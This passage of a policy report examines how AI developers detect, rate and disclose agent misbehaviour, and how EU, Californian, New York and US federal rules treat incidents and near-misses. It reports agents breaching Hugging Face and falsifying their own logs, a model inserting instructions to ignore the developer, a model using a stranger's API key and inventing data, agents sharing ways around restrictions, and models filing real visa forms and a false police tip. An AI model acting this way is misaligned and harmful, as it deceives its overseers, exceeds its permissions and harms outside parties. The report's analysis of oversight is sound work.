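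A rating from such a monitor is preliminary. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for outside developers about a similar tool, explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review but doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed anyone. The tool can also miss problems or flag legitimate work.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

In March, OpenAI said it sent higher-severity cases for human review within 30 minutes. Automatic alerts now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something misaligned or dangerous. Under rules announced in August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI expects those responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. The company is also rewriting its incident response plan to make clear when staff should escalate a concern, which teams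 must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

The important change is that uncertainty about an alert now leads to a pause. On June 27, on-call staff correctly identified what had triggered an alert but still advised that the test could continue. The new rule would have required a pause despite their correct explanation, because the alert was true and a test can continue only if staff show that the alert is false.

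However, the rule would have applied only if that alert had received the top rating. OpenAI describes no time limit for less severe alerts, although it says it is working towards tiered responses. If the new alerts use the same scale as the March monitor, five months of real coding work would never have triggered the 30-minute limit. A limit that applies so rarely takes little effort to enforce, but it doesn't cover events that the monitor has rated too low.

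Half an hour is also a long time for an AI agent. During the July breach, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity without waiting for a person. It would make sense to start with tests, where a mistaken shutdown loses a few hours of computing, before using automatic shutdowns on large training runs.

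The August rules also widened what the monitors cover. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in its more powerful Astra class, it also requires monitoring of all other tool use. The wider coverage will produce more alerts even if the agents behave as before, so any comparison of monthly totals from before and after August has to account for it.

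### The September framework

The August rules cover when staff should stop an activity. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets separate rules for what the company will tell the public. OpenAI published it on September 16, twelve days after outsiders reported on its agents' use of a German wiki. Until then, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company had often saved several cases for one publication or put them in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

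Any OpenAI employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then review what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether the case needs further investigation (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). An employee who wants a case published and is overruled can take it to senior leadership (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

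| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little more investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex ones, such as those that may require telling a third party | No fixed time |

A case that affects a third party is therefore likely to end up on the track with no deadline. This is defensible, because publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it can do harm. OpenAI says it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. Wildland fire has a similar problem, and crews often wait longest to read about the worst events.

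How strict the targets are also depends on when the clock starts. Six business days is fast if counted from when someone flags a case, but if the count starts only once the leaders have assigned a track, the case could already have waited for weeks. A company copying the framework should start the clock at the first flag and publish both the flag date and the date the track was assigned.

OpenAI employees make every decision, including those on appeal. In aviation's reporting system, NASA has that role, and it has no product to protect. A formal appeal is still useful because it at least leaves a record that someone objected.

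### Publishing cases for what they can teach

OpenAI says it publishes incidents because they may help other developers recognise a problem, expose a weak safeguard or "challenge assumptions about model behaviour", as quoted in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Fried and Sabin write that the framework favours openness even when nobody is sure how much an incident matters, and OpenAI will publish before it has fully fixed the behaviour. Harm is therefore not the main test, and a new kind of misbehaviour can qualify even if it did no damage. England's health service similarly chooses some incidents for what investigators can learn from them.

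Two of the six cases that OpenAI published with the framework show the advantage. When a task grows too long for a model to process at once, the model can write a summary and continue from that. In one case, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had added instructions unrelated to the task, including directions to ignore messages from the developer.

This would probably get the lowest rating on a scale based on harm. But a developer's instructions are one of the barriers that keep an agent within its limits, and the model was writing text that could later remove that barrier. To rate the potential severity, an analyst would need to know whether the model went on to obey the added instructions. The analyst would also need to know how many summaries OpenAI had searched to find these 27, in order to judge how common the behavior is. OpenAI warns that its six reports don't show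 how often such incidents happen.

In the second case, a model had to answer a routine question about earnings in a California county. It searched public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for API keys (which work like passwords for programs) that people had exposed by mistake. It used one without permission, and when it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source it had been asked to use.

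OpenAI discovered this on May 25. The next day, other agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials, as did the agents behind the July breach. The direct result in May was a wrong answer and the unauthorised use of a stranger's key. A rater didn't need to foresee the July breach to take the May incident seriously, because a model that will use someone else's key without permission to look up earnings may do the same to reach something more valuable.

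OpenAI published the case on September 16, 114 days after discovering it. For the altered summaries, the delay was 38 days. The new framework's targets did not yet exist, but both delays are far longer than it would allow for a simple case. Another of the six reports describes agents using the package store as a message board, the same behaviour a team at OpenAI had seen in late May.

OpenAI first explained its silence about the German wiki by saying that the activity resembled misalignment it had already described. Because the framework emphasises learning and favours new mechanisms, someone could use it to justify the same decision again. Familiar behaviour still needs a report if it has started to affect outsiders, has become more common, or continues after the developer thought it had fixed the cause. OpenAI says it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers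 and regulators, and these three would be a good start.

### Anthropic's search for less serious cases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found most of its minor incidents by reviewing old records. It began the review in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The company then looked for other cases as serious as these. When it stopped finding any, it widened the search to milder ones.

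Anthropic published the milder incidents on October 9. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, ran commands on a university's server, reached public data that normally costs money, and used link shorteners to get around limits in Anthropic's own tools. The two cases that drew the most attention involved government forms. The dates below come from *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), in the partisan outlet PJ Media, and from a White House statement in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

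| Event | Date | Anthropic discovered it | Anthropic told the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 US visa applications | August 2025 | Late September 2026, according to the White House | October 8, 2026 |
| One more visa application | May 2026 | Late September 2026, according to the White House | October 8, 2026 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | October 7, 2026 |

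Anthropic described an unreleased model that had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not name the agencies. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the State Department's spokesman said that all 20 visa applications were incomplete, so the department never processed them.

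The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The police website's spam filter caught the tip, and no detective received it.

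The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The notification came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. A strict deadline for telling victims could have shortened only the last nine days. The first visa forms went unnoticed for even longer, about thirteen months. Companies that promise fast disclosure should also publish how long they take to discover incidents, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives them no reason to look for incidents sooner.

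Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and nobody has shown that their actual severity was higher. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that the company also warned against playing the findings down, because the same behaviour could do much more harm as models become more capable.

The worst credible result of this tip was probably some wasted police time, since it named nobody and gave no way to reply. To rate it as a potential false arrest, a rater would have to assume a named person, a detective who believed an anonymous message, and no evidence pointing elsewhere. The case still deserves attention because the police's own spam filter stopped the tip, and the police did not know they were part of a test. The visa forms also stopped at the receiving end. Nothing on Anthropic's side prevented harm in either case, so a rater should not count the harmless outcome as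 a success for Anthropic's safeguards.

In a contrasting case from the July disclosures, an unreleased model broke off its attack when it identified the target as a real organisation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Anthropic saw this as encouraging but said that it needed more testing. In this case the last barrier was the model's behaviour, which the developer can study and try to strengthen.

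The university server incident probably deserves a higher rating than either the tip or the visa forms. Claude Mythos Preview was using a public analysis tool on the university's website when it ran into an error. It found a script that would return any requested file, used it to read the script's own code, and found a flaw that let it run its own commands on the server to finish the calculation. Its purpose was innocent, but it had gained a kind of control over someone else's computer that an intruder would want, and only its choice of commands limited the damage. Anthropic considers all the October cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins, though this one comes closest to them.

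The cases also need different fixes. Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. But in another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission and submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Training a model to stop at obstacles won't help much if it misidentifies the last step. Anthropic's immediate remedy, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, covers both kinds of case. Anthropic also says it now has tools that detect and block such actions automatically.

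### How a search can miss a whole batch

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins. SecurityWeek reports that the search missed a separate batch, which Anthropic found only in August while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Better ratings could not have found it, because no rater had seen those transcripts.

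In a passage that PJ Media quotes, Anthropic explained that it later extended its search from cybersecurity tests to a much wider range of sessions in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found no further case of similar severity. That is reassuring about break-ins, but the result doesn't cover any transcripts that the search again left out.

Anthropic attributed the break-ins to two habits. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, so it already had minor examples on record, as OpenAI did with agents that used other people's keys. It is hard to say how strong a warning these were without knowing how many other mild habits listed in the system cards led to nothing.

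METR's agreement with Anthropic may help it find out what staff knew before the incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. METR had narrower access at OpenAI, so it has a better chance of finding this out at Anthropic. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend.

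There is less to compare for other developers. The Indian Express reports that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. OpenAI says the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. Without one, silence from Google DeepMind, xAI or other developers is hard to interpret, because a company that reports no minor incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them. Until October 2026, for example, Anthropic would have appeared to have a clean record on visa forms. It is therefore useful to start by asking any developer how many sessions it has searched and what it searched for.

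### Too many cases to read

OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which their models had got around monitors or other safeguards, according to an Axios report that Mother Jones relayed in September 2026. Most of the cases were not public, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm from most of them. Many may have come from tests that the companies set up to provoke such behaviour. Even so, reviewing 30,000 cases at an hour each would take one person about seventeen working years.

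The "no known harm" category can also include incidents whose harm hasn't been discovered. In August, the police tip would have belonged there, because Anthropic hadn't found it and it was sitting in the police's spam folder.

Monitors add to the pile, because serious misbehaviour is rare and even a very accurate monitor makes mistakes. Suppose a monitor reviews 10 million sessions and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones:

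10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 false alerts

Suppose also that 50 of the sessions contain serious misbehaviour and the monitor catches 45 of them. The table shows how the workload changes with the false-alarm rate if each alert takes 15 minutes.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Hours to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 45 | 0.4% | 2,511 |
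| 0.01% | 1,000 | 45 | 4% | 261 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 45 | 31% | 36 |

At the middle rate, a reviewer would read about 22 false alerts for every real one, which a team could manage. A company can move from the middle row to the bottom one by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor would then probably catch fewer than 45 of the real cases, and the alert count wouldn't show that it was missing more of them.

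OpenAI's false-alarm rate in March must have been at least as low as the one in the middle row. Even if all of its moderate alerts, about 1,000, had been false, the rate would have been below 0.01%. The results don't support an equally definite conclusion about missed cases.

Anthropic's published rates are similarly low. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses for getting around restrictions and fewer than 0.0002% for clearly dishonest behaviour. In 10 million responses, that would be fewer than 1,000 and 20 cases respectively. A false-alarm rate of 0.0001% could account for half the dishonesty cases, so the percentage means little until someone has read them.

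### Grouping the alerts

Reading alerts in groups saves time and helps people see patterns. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it does something similar with the ChatGPT conversations of users who allow it. AI models look for chats in which the user's mood got worse, assess whether ChatGPT did something misaligned to cause it, and cluster the results into common themes. A developer could similarly group alerts about agents by what the agent did to get around an obstacle.

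OpenAI's six September reports show why the method an agent used matters more than the task it was doing. In one report, a model had found the right answer to a question about the size of lakes but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet for that purpose. The uploads in that report happened in October 2025 and January 2026. In April, a group of agents that had been told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to a public site so they could share it. Sorting these incidents by method would show agents repeatedly putting files on the public internet without permission, a pattern that sorting by task would split into a citation problem and a teamwork problem.

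A rule like the EU's, which adds up related incidents at banks over six months, would have connected these cases by January or April. But OpenAI didn't discover the lakes case until May 25. A rule for recurring incidents therefore has to use the date each incident happened, and someone has to reapply it whenever old cases are discovered.

A serious case can also go unnoticed in a large group of alerts. Among 400 alerts about uploaded files, most may involve charts and tables while one involves a customer's passwords. Analysts should give each group the rating of its worst known member until someone has read enough of the others to split it. They should record how often each method appears per million sessions, because one method can spread while the total stays steady.

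### Sampling and auditing low-rated sessions

People will never read most low-rated sessions, but they can read a random sample. If a reviewer reads *n* of them and finds nothing serious, then at 95% confidence the share of serious sessions in that group is still only known to be below about

3 / *n*

This makes it hard to check everything by sampling. Suppose the monitor gave 20,000 of 10 million sessions a low alert and the rest no alert. Reviewers read 600 sessions from each group and find nothing serious.

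| Group | Sessions | Sample | Serious cases that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low alert | 20,000 | 600 | 100 |
| No alert | 9,980,000 | 600 | About 50,000 |

Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 sessions to bring the second figure down to 100. They should spend most of their time on the low alerts, where each hour rules out more. Among these, they could read a larger share of the sessions in which an agent reached a network, used a credential or wrote somewhere other agents could read, because those steps came before the worst incidents of 2026.

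Reviewing a small random sample of sessions with no alert can't prove that serious cases are absent, but it is still worthwhile because it may reveal a type of behaviour that the monitor wasn't set up to detect. The developer can then search all the old transcripts for that behaviour, as Anthropic did when it widened its review to forms and access tokens.

An audit should also test the reviewers. The second person to read a session should record a rating before seeing the first one or learning how the episode ended. Staff can plant sessions with known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many receive a low rating. OpenAI's red-teaming already produces such sessions, so the company could publish the share that its monitor caught alongside the number of alerts.

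None of this covers sessions missing from the records. The simplest protection against another lost batch is to compare the number of transcripts with the number of runs in the computing logs. If the logs contain 150,000 runs and the reviewers have 141,000 transcripts, they should find the other 9,000 before they rate anything.

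## Which AI incidents must be reported to governments

A developer with complete transcripts and careful reviewers can still withhold most of what it finds from governments. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the main AI reporting rules and found that no binding rule requires a company to report a near-miss in its own right. US agencies began asking for such reports in October 2026, but companies can decline.

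| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National regulators | Not covered |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incident", including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | Only as part of other duties |
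| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour reports | One trigger requires no harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | California's definition | 72 hours | State government | As in California |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Process still in design in October |
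| Federal voluntary practices | "SI control incident" | None that binds | Centres at NIST and the NSA | Included |

### Europe's "serious incident"

As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) set out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
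- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Because the definition uses the words "leads to", a company would probably have nothing to report if an agent got into a power station's controls and an engineer stopped it before it changed anything. The item on fundamental rights doesn't require a set amount of harm, but an on-call engineer can't easily tell whether someone has broken EU law. Gomez and colleagues point out that this is a legal standard, which is hard to apply under time pressure.

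Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice specifies how. Companies that sign it agree to report incidents even when their model's role is only reasonably likely. They have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The code covers near-misses only as part of other tasks, such as updating a risk assessment, so the AI Office might learn of one long after it happened.

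OpenAI notified EU authorities about its agents' breach of Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The company may have done so out of caution rather than because the rules required it. GovAI adds that the EU rules don't require anyone to commission an independent investigation afterwards or to share the lessons routinely with other developers.

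### California's threshold

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
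2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

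The first three require harm, so only the fourth can apply to an event that hurt nobody. The first, for example, would not apply if a thief had copied a model's weights but not yet used them.

At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

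Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the first three categories, because nobody was hurt, but less clearly right for the fourth. The agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception meant to defeat monitoring. The exemption for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI designed the test they were taking to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. If it doesn't apply, the outcome would depend on whether the breach showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A lawyer could argue that agents capable of such a breach are closer to causing a billion-dollar attack, or that stealing test answers shows no such increase in risk. In the quoted remark, Snow doesn't say which condition the breach failed to meet.

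State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, but OpenAI, which opposed it, now also wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If events like the Hugging Face breach don't qualify, the summary could be empty in a year with several serious near-misses.

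Sidhu and colleagues write that New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version had tied incidents to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the state. New York should therefore receive reports of the same small set of events sooner than California does.

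### The federal process

After Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had submitted real visa applications during tests, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents "immediately" and to repair any damage quickly. Later that month it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a system for those reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, November 3, 2026) suggests that this response may matter more than the visa applications did. Companies would still need to know what counts as an incident, and whether "immediately" means immediately after the event or after its discovery.

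Three agencies published more detailed guidance on October 16. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. (NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA handles civilian cybersecurity. The title refers to "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order that, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, told agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".)

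The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". An incident can meet this definition without causing harm. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it, so the definition excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions.

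According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one". This differs from the usual meaning in safety work. If an agent broke out of its limits but harmed nobody, a safety officer at a mine or an airline would call that a near-miss. The federal agencies call it an incident and use "near-miss" for an agent that almost broke out, so their counts can't be compared with counts that use the usual definition.

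The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to share both kinds of event with centres at NIST and the NSA, and to give the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate. Companies must still meet existing legal duties, including cybersecurity reports to CISA.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly adding a section on misuse and malfunction, and to study what AI incident reports should contain. These plans are also for guidance, not a legal duty to report.

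### Three cases against the thresholds

The rules differ on whether three of the incidents from 2026 must be reported. The table gives the most natural reading of each rule, except where it gives the California officials' position on the breach. A regulator could disagree with these readings.

| Case | EU | California and New York | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Arguable under the Act, probably reportable under the code | Not reportable, according to California | Control incident |
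| Agents fill a little-used German wiki | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Probably a control incident |
| A model sends police a false tip, which a spam filter stops | Not reportable | Not reportable | Control incident or near-miss |

Under the AI Act, the breach would be reportable only if it counted as serious harm to property, which is debatable if the company contained the attack. The code covers cyberattacks directly, so that question doesn't arise.

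The agents left the wiki somewhat disorganized and took up its moderator's time, which is hard to describe as serious harm. But they had also used the site to share ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions, so they were compromising the operator's controls even though they had permission to browse the web.

The false tip is the hardest case under the federal definition. The model's instructions did not mention forms, so a reviewer would have to find that it broke an implicit policy. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised communications with outside parties, and an invented tip to the police fits that description well. A reviewer who thought a single anonymous form too small to be "significant" could still record it as a near-miss. The spam filter doesn't affect either classification, because the definition concerns only what the agent did. Under the European and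 state laws, the filter makes the event less likely to count as a reportable incident.

These cases also suggest that the reporting threshold matters more than the deadline. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip well within 15 days of finding it, but no deadline applies to an event below the threshold.

### A proposal for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues propose a common test for when an incident in one country should concern others. They started with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI rules, incident databases and other fields, and kept eight, each of which became a gate in a flowchart with three outcomes. "Escalate" mobilises an international response, "alert" shares information or offers help, and "discard" means no international action.

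| Gate | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Continue | Discard |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Did AI give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone take a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, or does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4 | Do recent incidents share its cause? | Add them together and continue | Assess it alone and continue |
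| 5 | Has harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Does its spread across borders require a joint response? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Continue |
| 7 | Has it done irreversible harm with consequences in other countries? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Was it a near-miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? | Alert | Discard |

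Gate 3 fills the main gap in the European and Californian laws by requiring escalation when model weights are stolen, even if nobody has used them yet. Public health has a similar rule, which requires countries to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however mild.

Near-misses have their own gate, gate 8, because gate 5 measures actual severity and a near-miss has little. Gate 8 assesses potential severity and then relevance elsewhere. If a serious near-miss came from a fault in one company's own system, Gomez and colleagues would discard it at the international level and leave any follow-up to that company or its government.

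Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten real incidents. Five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly and the exposure ended within hours, so the actual severity was only 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if a criminal had found the database first. Gate 8 identified this difference between actual and potential severity, and Gomez and colleagues judge it the best-performing gate for incidents of this type.

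The test is encouraging, but the same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and applied the gates. Other assessors might have reached different answers. The test was also inconsistent with the proposal, which excludes no field of use at gate 2. It discarded a case about military targeting because it was military, although its estimated severity was the highest of the ten. Another discarded case was about OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities to violent chats before a school shooting. It failed the first gate because AI had not caused the shooting, so the criteria can exclude a failure to escalate.

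Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't specified how to treat near-misses in which a working safeguard prevented harm, as opposed to those that ended well by chance. The ARMS method from aviation would give the second kind a far higher risk score.

The time limits at gate 4 may also be too short. Incidents with the same technical cause count together if they happen within about 30 days of each other. The limit is about 60 days for incidents that share a pattern of use and about 90 for those in which different models behave alike. At OpenAI, staff noticed agents misusing the company's package store around May 26 and again on June 27, about 32 days later. Someone applying the 30-day limit strictly would not have counted the two events together.

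The Hugging Face breach could be escalated at gate 3 or lead to an alert at gate 8. OpenAI's agents attacked another company for more than a day without OpenAI knowing, so someone could say that OpenAI lacked a "confirmed" ability to intervene, which would mean escalating at gate 3. But one could also say that OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time, which would lead to the alert at gate 8. The false tip would be discarded because it could not credibly have done severe harm.

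### Should companies have to report near-misses?

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Most of the 2026 cases happened at those stages. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious near-misses, rules on what data companies must keep, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

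The timing of the Hugging Face case supports the idea. If a 15-day reporting duty had covered the late-May observation, OpenAI would have had to report it by about June 10, a month before the attack began. Even if a regulator had done nothing with the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and the people who dealt with the store's failure in July might then have known about the message board.

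Gomez and colleagues argue that developers see most of the early signs but have the least incentive to report them, while outsiders who could assess the harm can't see the event that started it. Automatic monitors don't solve this on their own. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Experience in other industries suggests that public databases aren't enough. Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine industries they studied also had other reporting systems. They also found that AI's independent databases lack support from companies and often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for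 reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

Opponents can object that regulators would receive too many reports to handle. This is a strong argument against a duty to investigate every near-miss, but a weak one against a duty to report the worse ones. OpenAI's March monitor produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or 2,400 a year. Five companies reporting at that rate would send 12,000 a year. At 15 minutes each, screening them would take 3,000 hours, or about two full-time staff. Even ten times as many reports would need fewer than 20 people. Investigating them all would be impossible, but NASA's aviation system also studies only some of its reports in full.

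Legal exposure is a more serious problem. A company that reports a near-miss hands over evidence that its controls failed. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it lets the attorney general pass them to the legislature and the federal government. California's attorney general has already announced an investigation of the OpenAI breach. Wei and Heim propose separating learning from accountability. A body such as NIST, which doesn't regulate AI companies, could receive reports from them, much as NASA does from pilots.

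NASA protects pilots who made honest mistakes, but a legal shield for an AI company could also cover a decision to save money by running tests without monitors. A trial program could waive penalties only for failures that the company reported promptly, had not caused deliberately and had not already been told to fix. Confidentiality would also be harder to keep. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a few technical details could identify one of them.

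Those details can also help attackers, because a report that explains how an agent escaped describes a weakness that other companies may still have. California allows officials to leave security-sensitive information out of the annual summary, and the federal practices direct reports to specialist centres. But secrecy can also keep the warning from other developers, who need it most. The recipient of a report could tell them privately within days what kind of weakness the agent used, and publish the rest once they had fixed it.

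The last objection is that there is no agreed definition of an AI near-miss. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near-miss as an open problem, along with whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. A mandatory rule doesn't need a general definition, because it can name specific events, as the US mining regulator does with roof falls and fires. A first list for AI could include an agent that reaches a forbidden network, uses someone else's credentials or interferes with its own monitoring. Any list will miss new kinds of event, just as the mining list leaves out trucks that nearly hit someone. Companies and employees could report those through a voluntary channel, and regulators could add the ones that recur to the mandatory list.
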